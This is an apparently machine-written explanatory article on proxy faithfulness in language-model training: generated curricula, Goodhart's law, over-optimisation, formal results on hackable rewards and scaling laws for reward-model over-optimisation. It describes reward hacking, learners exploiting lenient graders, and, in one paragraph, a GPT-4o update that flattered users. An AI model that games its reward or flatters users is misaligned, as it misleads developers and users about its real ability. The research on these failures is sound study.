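# Proxy faithfulness in training: keeping a curriculum's objective aligned with the true target

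## Training on generated tasks, and Goodhart's law

A language model gets better at mathematics or programming partly by practice. It attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Increasingly, another model writes the tasks, and sometimes the answers too. The model's scores on this material are a *proxy* for the *target*, which is how well it would do on the tasks people actually have. Proxy faithfulness is the degree to which raising the proxy also raises the target. When faithfulness is low, scores can keep rising while the model gets no better at the tasks people actually have.

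In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) built a set of hard mathematics problems by keeping only those that a small language model failed in all 128 attempts. Training the model directly on these problems soon stalls. So a second copy of the model, the *task generator*, writes easier problems with answers, and the first copy, the *learner*, practises on them. This could work because a model that cannot solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule. The changing selection of problems on which the learner trains is called the *curriculum*.

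### Rewards and gradient steps

The training discussed here is reinforcement learning. The learner writes an answer y to a task x, and a grader gives the answer a numerical score called the reward, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An algorithm then takes a gradient step, which changes all the learner's parameters slightly and at once, in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The parameters, together written θ, are the billions of numbers that determine what the learner writes.

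A common way to estimate that direction is to compare attempts with one another. Let the learner attempt one problem N times, with rewards r₁ to r_N and mean r̄. Attempt i then gets the weight

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

which researchers call its advantage. The step makes answers with a positive weight more probable and answers with a negative weight less so. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success has weight 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the step. The same happens if all eight succeed. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, call this the zero-advantage trap, and Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, proved that most existing methods cannot learn from questions that a model always fails or always solves.

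A learner may fail a problem 128 times in a row and still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries on average, it has about an 88 per cent chance of failing 128 tries in a row. But at eight attempts a visit, fewer than one visit in a hundred to such a problem would include a success, and the learner would learn nothing from the rest.

### Why people generate tasks

A surprisingly large share of existing problems fall into this trap. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 public mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, attempt each one eight times. It solved 81.5 per cent of them every time and 6.3 per cent never, so only 12.2 per cent gave a mixture of successes and failures. A problem's difficulty also depends on how long the model's answer is allowed to be. On a harder portion of the collection, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000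 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) cut the share of never-solved problems from 33.1 to 10.6 per cent. A collection that suits one model can be useless for its successor, which is why, as Foster and colleagues observe, people put so much effort into producing new questions of suitable difficulty.

That effort is considerable. For a model that operates a computer through its screen, the task writer must supply an instruction, a starting state for the machine and a program that recognises success. All three must agree, which is the reason *UI-Mate* (2026) gives for automating the work. In specialised fields, there may also be few real tasks. Lu and colleagues started with 340 expert-selected finance questions and used their method to produce more than 14,000 from them.

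Training on generated tasks can improve a model's performance on problems that the generator did not write. In the same study, further training on generated mathematics problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8, whereas training on the full collection of 78,000 raised it by 1.1 points. The benchmarks include competitions such as the AIME, an American school contest.

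Some researchers also train the generator. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a growing body of such work in mathematics and software. The most direct examples are systems whose generators are designed to produce tasks that are neither trivial nor unsolvable. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a "conjecturer" model writes a simpler, related problem for each one the learner has not yet solved. Lean, a formal proof checker, marks the learner's attempts.

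### Target, proxy and the two loops

Some notation makes the difference between target and proxy exact. Let P be the target distribution, meaning the real tasks with the frequencies at which they occur in use, and let u(x, y) be the correct judgement of answer y to task x. Let Q be the distribution of generated tasks, and r(x, y) the reward that the training program computes. The learner with parameters θ supplies the answers in both cases. Then

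T(θ) = average of u(x, y) over tasks x drawn from P

S(θ) = average of r(x, y) over tasks x drawn from Q

where T is the target and S the proxy. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, insist on this double character: a proxy consists of a scoring rule and a distribution of data, and either can be at fault. The difference between the two averages splits accordingly:

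S − T = (average of r over Q − average of u over Q) + (average of u over Q − average of u over P)

The first bracket is the error from marking wrongly, and the second is the error from setting the wrong tasks. The proxy starts to become unfaithful when the difference grows as S rises, not merely when it is large. A proxy that is ten points too high throughout training is still good for training, since every gain on it is an equal gain on the target.

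A skewed mix of generated problems can raise the proxy while the target falls, even when all the marking is correct. Suppose the real problems are half algebra and half geometry, but the generator writes nine algebra problems for every geometry problem. The learner solves 20 per cent of each kind before training, and 30 per cent of the algebra and 5 per cent of the geometry afterwards. Its score on the generated problems, the proxy, has risen from 20 to 27.5 per cent, while its score on the real problems, the target, has fallen from 20 to 17.5 per cent. Similar runs occur in practice. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failures in small-scale reinforcement learning, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

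With a trained generator there are two loops. In the inner loop the learner practises on a batch of tasks, taking gradient steps that raise S:

θ ← θ + η∇S(θ)

Here ∇S is the direction in which S increases fastest, and η is the step size. In the outer loop, an algorithm changes the tasks. If the generator is a model with parameters φ, the tasks come from a distribution Q(φ), and the outer loop adjusts φ to raise its own score, G(φ). G might be highest when the learner's solve rate, the fraction of its attempts at a task that succeed, is near one half. It might instead be the learner's improvement on a few of the hard real problems, which is what Sundaram and colleagues chose. Neither loop computes T, and at best G contains an estimate of it.

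Because Q changes whenever φ does, S measures something different from one week of training to the next, so a higher average reward may mean a better learner or only easier problems. Hand-built curricula have the same problem. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot in stages. The curriculum reached walking speeds of 1.7 metres per second in one stage but restarted at 1.0 in the next, because the saved file held the robot's control network but not the curriculum's level. It stayed at 1.0 for 2,000 iterations. Bora's remedy is to save the level with the network and to compare stages only on one fixed set of conditions.

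### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the name for the general suspicion of proxies, comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the Bank of England published a finding by Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, that the British demand for money (the amount people and firms wish to hold, given their incomes and the interest rate) followed a fairly stable pattern. If so, the Bank could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone, and it used the finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending. The reform came in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 lending and the broad money supply grew far faster than the pattern predicted. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that his equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

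Goodhart's own explanation is that the reform led banks to compete for deposits by offering interest rates so high that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Critics blamed lax policy instead. Goodhart was more struck that equations of this type performed poorly in most developed economies between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred, kept working. Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a jocular footnote for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975.

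The footnote concerned any "observed statistical regularity", which Goodhart expected to "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, and Strathern took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. (The "target" of the adage is the number that people push on, so it corresponds to the proxy S and not to T.)

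Goodhart's law can apply even when the correlation between a proxy and its target is real. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with sales of wedding rings, which in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve nothing, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Similarly, models that do well on generated algebra may generally do well on real algebra, because both require the same skill. But training to raise the generated score can succeed without improving that skill, for instance by fitting a template that the generator overuses.

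Goodhart's law comes from a footnote and has no theorem behind it. It originally described people responding to a new policy, whereas a gradient step involves no such response, only a search for whatever raises a number. The 1975 wording also includes a "tend to" that the popular version lacks, and Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated the matter for effect. Read strictly, the adage is false of model training, since Lu and colleagues trained a model to raise its score on generated problems and its performance on other problems rose by 8.6 points. The law is still a reason not to assume that a correlation observed before training will hold afterward.

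### Overfitting and over-optimisation

*Overfitting* is the established machine-learning term for doing well in training and badly afterwards, but it covers only half of the subject here. A learner has overfitted if, for example, it memorises the answers to 500 generated training problems and then does badly on 500 new problems from the same generator, marked by the same grader. The measure is the same and only the sample has changed. If the learner does well on the new problems too but is still no better at the real ones, the failure is *over-optimisation*. The learner has improved at S, but improving at S no longer improves its performance on T.

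Generating more problems will cure overfitting, and testing on fresh ones will detect it, but neither cures nor detects over-optimisation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a program trained to detect cows in pictures of grassy fields. The program may learn to rely on the grass, and more pictures of cows on grass will not reveal this error, though a picture of a cow on sand can.

Lambert's lecture on training from human feedback, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, illustrates the point with an episode at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released a GPT-4o update that agreed with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Part of the reward had come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on standard benchmarks, and trial users preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but no pre-release test measured flattery.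 More ratings would hardly have helped, since people liked the answers.

Lambert concludes that over-optimisation is a problem of measurement, not of generalisation (whether success on training cases carries over to new ones). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose treating it as a generalisation problem. They would replace the single proxy with a large family of specific requirements, each with its own scoring rule, data and pass mark, then train on some requirements and test on others. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Testing on unseen requirements would catch faults that testing on unseen examples cannot, but only if the family represents what people want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list how to choose such a family as an open problem.

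### Where the proxy can be wrong

In a generated curriculum, S can diverge from T because of the mix of tasks, the answers supplied with them, the reward, the generator's own score, or the small sample of real tasks used as a check.

The mix of training tasks goes wrong when a generator produces tasks that are easy to write. Lu and colleagues asked a strong model for variations on hard mathematics problems and often got the original problem back with shallow changes. In a controlled comparison, training on these variations led to an average score of 63.9, compared with 65.3 for training on the original problems alone.

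Unchecked answers from the generator are a danger. If the stated answer to a problem is wrong, a correct solution scores 0 and the generator's mistake scores 1, so each gradient step on that problem pushes the learner towards the mistake. Formal proof avoids this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and the proof checker is sound, the criterion and the desired outcome coincide, so r equals u in the notation above. The tasks may still be the wrong ones, because a checker can certify the proof of a theorem that is irrelevant to the problems anyone wants solved.

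Outside formal proof, even a program that checks answers tends to test only part of the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward for the right final answer ignores the steps that led to it, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound derivation. *UI-Mate* requires each checking program to return 0 on the computer's starting state and 1 on a finished example, but this tests only consistency. If the instruction is to correct a report and save it, a checker that looks only for a file with the right name passes both tests. The system therefore has a separate repair stage to examine whether the checker captures the instruction.

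The score that controls the curriculum can fail even when the reward for single tasks is sound. Bora trained a robot to lift one leg, and raised the height of the movement whenever the tracking error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, but the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its position by about 1.03 radians (59 degrees), and the robot kept both feet on the ground. Averaging hid the error because it affected one joint for only part of the motion. The curriculum advanced seven times, at nearly the fastest rate the rules allowed, and the test never held it back.

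Real tasks kept aside as a check are the obvious safeguard, but they are scarce, which is why people generate tasks. Verma recounts a comparison in which the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 questions to 500. For a model that answers half of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 8.3 percentage points on 36 questions and 2.2 on 500. The smaller test can therefore easily rank two training methods in the wrong order when their true accuracies differ by five points.

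## When a gain on the proxy is a gain on the target

Training raises S without computing T, so inferring that T has also risen requires an assumption that connects the two. Such assumptions range from nearly trivial to so strict that almost no proxy anyone would want to use satisfies them.

### Holding the tasks fixed

Sort the generated tasks into kinds. Let qₖ be the share of kind k in the training mix and sₖ the learner's solve rate on it, so that S is the sum of qₖsₖ over all kinds. If a round of training changes the shares to q′ₖ and the solve rates to s′ₖ, the change in the score splits exactly:

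S′ − S = Σ qₖ(s′ₖ − sₖ) + Σ (q′ₖ − qₖ)s′ₖ

The first sum is the improvement in solving, measured on the old mix. The second is the effect of changing the mix. Suppose a learner solves 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones. On an even mix it scores 60 per cent. If the curriculum moves to 80 per cent easy and 20 per cent hard, it scores 78 per cent. Neither solve rate has changed, so the first sum is zero and the whole 18-point gain comes from the change in mix.

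The training score can also fall while the learner improves. Suppose the learner improves to 95 per cent on easy tasks and 45 per cent on hard ones, while the curriculum moves to one easy task for every four hard ones. The score falls from 60 to 55, although it would have risen to 70 on the old mix. Someone watching only the training score might stop a run that was going well.

Many curricula for language models deliberately shift the mix of training data. *CurES* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) draws each problem with a probability that depends on the learner's current solve rate p and is highest when p is one half.

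Zeng and colleagues chose this rule because a training step that makes a small change to the model's answers to a problem can change its solve rate there by at most √(2δp(1−p)), where p is the current solve rate and δ limits the size of the change in the answers. For δ = 0.01, this limit is 7.1 points at a solve rate of 50 per cent and 1.4 points at 99 per cent. The method beat GRPO, a standard training algorithm, by 3.3 points with a smaller model and 4.8 with a larger one over eight mathematics benchmarks. But the training score under such a rule stays near the middle whatever the learner does, and the formula limits only the size of a change on the practised problem, without showing whether that change helps on a real one.

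The remedy is to measure performance on one set of tasks and practise on another. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) defines the learner's performance as an average over a fixed distribution of target tasks and lets the curriculum use any task for practice.

Fixing the tasks removes the second sum but doesn't correct a mix that was wrong from the start, like the nine algebra problems for every geometry problem in the earlier example. Reporting solve rates separately for each kind of task helps with this. If the learner has improved on every kind, its average has improved on every possible mix, including the real one. This reasoning can fail when generated and real tasks sorted into the same kind differ. Generated "geometry" problems may come from only three templates, for example, while real geometry covers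 much more.

### Proxy and target close everywhere

A *policy* is a complete way of behaving. For a language model, it is the set of probabilities with which the model writes each possible answer to each task, and every setting of the parameters θ gives one policy. Suppose that S and T differ by at most d for every policy. Then, for a move from θ to θ′,

T(θ′) − T(θ) ≥ [S(θ′) − d] − [S(θ) + d] = S(θ′) − S(θ) − 2d

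so a proxy gain above 2d guarantees a target gain. With d at 3 points, a rise of 10 points in the proxy means a rise of at least 4 in the target, while a rise of 5 guarantees nothing. If the proxy always reads between 8 and 12 points too high, only the spread of 4 points matters, and any gain above 4 is enough.

The difficulty is that the condition must hold for every policy. Comparing S and T on the model before training gives the gap at only one policy. Training then moves the model towards policies with high S, where one would also expect to find answers that the grader marks too generously.

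If the marking is correct, the distributions of tasks alone supply a value for d. The *total variation distance* between the real tasks P and the generated tasks Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of tasks. It equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all tasks x. Writing s(x) for the learner's solve rate on task x,

S − T = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) s(x)

Since s(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the learner solves every task that Q over-represents and no others, and it then equals the total variation distance between P and Q. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction. So d is the total variation distance plus the largest share of answers that the grader misjudges under any policy (zero if the grader is never wrong).

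The resulting guarantee is weak. In the algebra and geometry example, the real mix was 50/50 and the generated mix was 90/10, a distance of 0.4, so only a proxy gain above 80 points would guarantee a gain on the target. A learner that starts at 20 per cent can gain at most 80 points. Even a 55/45 mix requires a proxy gain of more than 10 points.

A limit on frequency ratios is more useful late in training. If no task is more than w times as frequent among real tasks as among generated ones, the failure rate on real tasks is at most w times the failure rate on generated ones. In the example, w is 5 because geometry makes up half of the real tasks and a tenth of the generated ones, so a learner that fails 2 per cent of generated tasks fails at most 10 per cent of real ones. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, use such a limit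 to prove that classifiers trained on synthetic data also converge on real data. They add that the limit fails if the generator omits anything that occurs in real data, and that it is very hard to verify in realistic settings.

The total variation distance between real and generated images is often close to its maximum of 1. A program shown equal numbers of real and generated examples can tell which is which at most (1 + total variation)/2 of the time. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) found that a small four-layer network did this with nearly 100 per cent accuracy for every image generator they tried. The bound is then uninformative, yet adding generated images to the training data improved accuracy on real images that an adversary had slightly altered, by up to 7.5 per cent on a standard set of small photographs.

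Qi, Dai and Zhu (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data*, give a starker case. For random curves of a common (Gaussian) type, the total variation distance between a distribution and a rescaled copy is 1, even when the rescaling is slight, because a curve has infinitely many independent components and the scale can be determined exactly from a single curve. But if the copy's variance is 1 per cent larger, stretching each curve by half a per cent turns the original distribution into the copy.

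The *Wasserstein distance* captures this kind of closeness. It is the smallest average distance by which one must move the examples of one distribution to turn it into another. To get a bound from it, pair each generated task with a real one in the cheapest way. If the solve rate changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance between tasks, the two tasks in a pair differ in solve rate by at most ℓ times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

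|S − T| ≤ ℓ × (Wasserstein distance)

With ℓ = 0.5 and a distance of 0.04, d is 0.02, and any proxy gain above 4 points is also a gain on the target. Mixing in real data tightens the bound. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) considers training data with a synthetic share α. Only that share contributes to the error, so at α = 0.2 the gap is a fifth of the gap with synthetic data alone. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) has a similar term, which multiplies a closely related distance by the weight on the synthetic data.

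The argument depends on ℓ. Odunlami and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on the real data that the generator missed, even when the Wasserstein distance is tiny. Using 32,200 images that four generators had produced as counterparts to real photographs, they also built a classifier with an error rate of at most 0.5 per cent on the synthetic images and 99.25 per cent on the real ones. No test on synthetic images could have revealed this failure. In the same study, the synthetic and real errors of networks trained in the ordinary way rose and fell together, so such failures are possible but not typical.

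It is hard to see what could serve as ℓ for language tasks. Replacing "at least" with "at most" changes a mathematics problem by one word, but may turn a routine exercise into one the learner never solves.

### Gradients that point the same way

A gradient step produces one new policy, close to the old one, so a guarantee for a single step can use much weaker assumptions. Let g be the gradient of T at the current parameters and h the gradient of S. Training moves the parameters from θ to θ + ηh. Assume that T is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance the parameters move.

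At the start of the step, T rises at the rate g·h, the inner product of the two gradients, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Partway through, at step size t, the parameters have moved a distance t‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The gradient of T may by then have changed by Kt‖h‖, so the rate is at least g·h − Kt‖h‖². Adding up these rates from t = 0 to t = η gives

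T(θ + ηh) − T(θ) ≥ η g·h − ½Kη²‖h‖²

The right-hand side is positive when g·h is positive and η is less than 2g·h/(K‖h‖²). A short enough step on the proxy then raises T and so lowers the target loss, 1 − T.

Suppose both gradients have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.3 and K is 2. The guaranteed gain is then 0.3η − η², which is positive for steps below 0.3 and largest at η = 0.15, where it is 0.0225. A step along the target's own gradient would guarantee up to 0.25. The best guaranteed gain is proportional to the square of the cosine, so at a cosine of 0.3 it is only 9 per cent of the best gain guaranteed by training directly on the target.

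A step in a direction that is neutral for the target to first order can still increase the target loss. *Auxiliary Task Update Decomposition* (2021) proposes splitting the update from a secondary task into parts that help, hurt or do not affect the primary task, and removing the harmful part. It claims as a theorem that any step up to 1/K is then safe. The inequality above does not support this for the neutral part, and a small example contradicts it. If the primary loss is x² + y² and the model is at x = 1, y = 0, the y direction is neutral to first order, but any move along it raises the loss.

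One common kind of update has an exact formula instead of a bound. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies models that learn by imitating their own successful attempts, and compares the true improvement when a proxy defines success with the true improvement when the true reward does. At any point in a task, the first improvement divided by the second is the product of two factors. One is the correlation, across the possible next actions, between an action's value under the proxy and its value under the true reward. The other is how strongly the choice of action affects success under the proxy, relative to how strongly it affects true success. If the correlation is 0.6 and the choice of action affects proxy success twice as strongly as true success, the proxy gives 1.2 times the improvement. An imperfect proxy can therefore improve the model more in one step than the true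 reward does, but if the correlation is negative, the step makes the model worse.

All these guarantees cover one step at a time. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) notes this limit even for the simplest case, where proxy and target are the same function and any step below 2/K lowers the loss. When the two functions differ, their gradients can come to oppose each other as the model's parameters change. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, illustrate this with a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ². At θ = −20 both losses fall as θ increases, so the cosine similarity of their gradients is 1. At θ = 5 the main loss falls as θ increases but the auxiliary loss rises, so the cosine is −1. Training on the auxiliary loss alone takes θ to 0 from either point, which cuts the main loss from 900 to 100 if training starts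 at −20 but raises it from 25 to 100 if it starts at 5.

Du and colleagues therefore recompute the cosine at every step and ignore the auxiliary gradient whenever the cosine is negative. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise one class of image, with a second class as the auxiliary task. The cosine was higher for similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. The method took about 15,000 steps to switch off an unhelpful second class, a delay that Du and colleagues attribute partly to noise in the estimated cosine.

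The inner product can also guide the choice of tasks. Tzannetos and colleagues show that practising on task c improves performance on a target task by approximately η times the inner product of the two tasks' gradients, so the best choice is the task with the largest inner product. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this to language models. At the start of each round, it estimates the average gradient on a small, trusted set of validation problems. It then ranks the candidate training problems by the cosine between each problem's gradient and that average and, in its standard setting, trains on the top quarter.

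In their hardest test, they replaced the rewards on half of the training problems with coin flips. Such a problem appears to have a solve rate of 50 per cent, which is ideal by the usual standard of difficulty, but its gradient is zero on average because the reward does not depend on the answer. After 100 steps, the model trained with the gradient method averaged 44.4 per cent on competition problems outside the validation set. Random selection led to 37.2 per cent, and choosing problems with solve rates nearest to one half led to 15.2 per cent, since more than 80 per cent of the problems chosen that way were corrupted. The gradient method became less reliable during training, as the corrupted share of the problems it selected rose from 17.8 per cent at the start to 29.9 per cent by step 100.

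The method adds about 65 per cent overhead to training. It also needs validation problems that represent the target, because selecting by cosine similarity to the wrong gradient picks the wrong training problems. Researchers can also ask whether a gain on other proxies, including a reward for matching the model's own majority answer, is a gain on the target.

### No two policies in opposite order

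A stronger requirement than a safe next step is that no path of rising S ever lowers T. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. With an unhackable proxy, a gain on the proxy never lowers the target, although it may leave the target unchanged.

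Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that ignores these differences and gives 1 for each room is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

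These proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it can instead clean each room with some probability, the unhackable proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning every room half the time scores 1.0 on the proxy and has a true value of 1.5. Raising the attic's probability to 60 per cent and cutting the kitchen's to 30 per cent increases the proxy score to 1.1 but lowers the true value to 1.4.

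Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of policies has any volume, meaning all the action probabilities can vary a little in every direction, then two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Policies of equal value therefore lie on flat, parallel surfaces, and unless the two rewards have the same surfaces, some change of policy raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, because they too have volume.

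*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the result in terms of gradients, which shows how it relates to the previous condition. Whenever the gradients of S and T do not point in exactly the same direction, some small move raises S and lowers T. For example, with unit gradients and a cosine of 0.3, moving in one such direction raises S by 0.71 per unit of movement and lowers T by 0.46. But a short enough gradient step on S raises both. Hackability means that a harmful route exists, but training may never take it.

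The requirement is easier to meet for a finite set of policies, such as 20 saved versions of a model, because the proxy only has to avoid reversing any of 190 pairs. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set containing policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem slightly by identifying an exception, which occurs when the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. A non-constant reward then either rises or falls along that line, so any two such rewards rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders. The theorem only establishes that a suitable proxy exists, and its proof starts from the true reward, which people don't have.

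Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy can be hackable because it undervalues an excellent behaviour, even one that training would never have found. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A reversal too small to matter also makes a proxy hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes the second point for agents that train in an imperfect simulator. It bounds the size of a reversal when the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most δ in total variation. The bound grows roughly as δ times the square of the number of steps over which rewards count. With δ = 0.001 and rewards of at most 1 per step, it allows a reversal of about 0.1 out of a possible 10 in a 10-step task, and about 10 out of a possible 100 in a 100-step task. A simulator that is accurate enough for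 short tasks may therefore be too inaccurate for long ones.

Another relaxation, by Laidlaw and colleagues, requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that this definition lets the proxy and true reward differ without limit on behaviour the reference policy never produces, and strong optimisation may well produce such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people must restrict either the policies or the amount of optimisation, for instance by stopping early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives early stopping some support by proving that, under certain conditions, the true reward switches between rising and falling at most once as optimisation strengthens.

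### Correcting a proxy with a few true gradients

If some real tasks are available, one can also repair the proxy during training. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, do this with an algorithm called ProxyProx. At each round k it takes one noisy estimate gₖ of the true loss's gradient at the current parameters wₖ. It then approximately minimises, over new parameters w,

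L̂(w) + (gₖ − ∇L̂(wₖ))·(w − wₖ) + ‖w − wₖ‖²/(2η)

where L̂ is the proxy loss. The middle term tilts the proxy so that its slope at wₖ matches the estimated true slope. The last term discourages long moves, since the match holds only near wₖ.

For the two losses from Du and colleagues, a single true gradient is enough to correct the proxy exactly. At θ = 5 the true loss (θ − 10)² has slope −10 and the proxy θ² has slope 10, so a gradient descent step on the proxy would increase the true loss. The correction adds −20(θ − 5) to the proxy, which gives θ² − 20θ + 100, or (θ − 10)². The correction is exact because the two losses have the same curvature and differ only in slope.

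Similar curvature is all that the method asks of the proxy, and the two losses may have quite different minima. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Woodworth and colleagues prove that the number of true gradients needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to

δB²/ε + σ²B²/ε²

Here δ is the largest difference in curvature between the losses, B is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, and σ is the noise in the true gradients. For ordinary training, the curvature of the true loss replaces δ, so a good proxy shrinks the first term. It doesn't change the second term, so the benefit is small when the true gradients are very noisy.

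Woodworth and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of non-convex losses, such as a language model's. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the estimated true gradient is zero on problems that the learner fails at every attempt. The correction then cancels the proxy's slope at the current parameters, so they do not change.

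## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect reward

Suppose the task mix stays fixed and only the reward is flawed. The gradient-alignment inequality covers one short step, but training takes thousands, each moving the learner towards answers with high reward. To see how performance on the target changes over a whole run, we first need to measure how strongly training has optimised the reward.

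### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The model writes n answers to a task, a program scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. This can compete with reinforcement learning. In WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that choosing the best of 64 answers beat its model trained with reinforcement learning.

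The usual measure of optimisation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats. If a filter keeps only the best 1% of the original model's answers, each surviving answer becomes 100 times as likely, so the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

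For best-of-n there is an exact formula. Let q be the fraction of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹, and best-of-n therefore makes it nqⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of log q over winning answers is −1/n. Hence, if no two answers tie,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000. Because it grows slowly with n, people use reinforcement learning for stronger optimisation. On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

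### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

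The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The first formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 after 6.25 nats (n of about 1,400) and return to its starting value at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

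Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimisation. A larger learner gained less from the same proxy but peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the experiments covered only two learner sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

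How far it is safe to optimise should depend on how much data the proxy was trained on, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They start from a limit on any optimiser. Suppose the true scores of the original model's answers are normal with standard deviation σ. A general inequality for KL divergence then says that a policy K nats away can raise the average true score by at most

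K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). Two nats can therefore improve the true score by at most two standard deviations, and eight nats by at most four. This explains why the gold score initially grows like the square root of KL.

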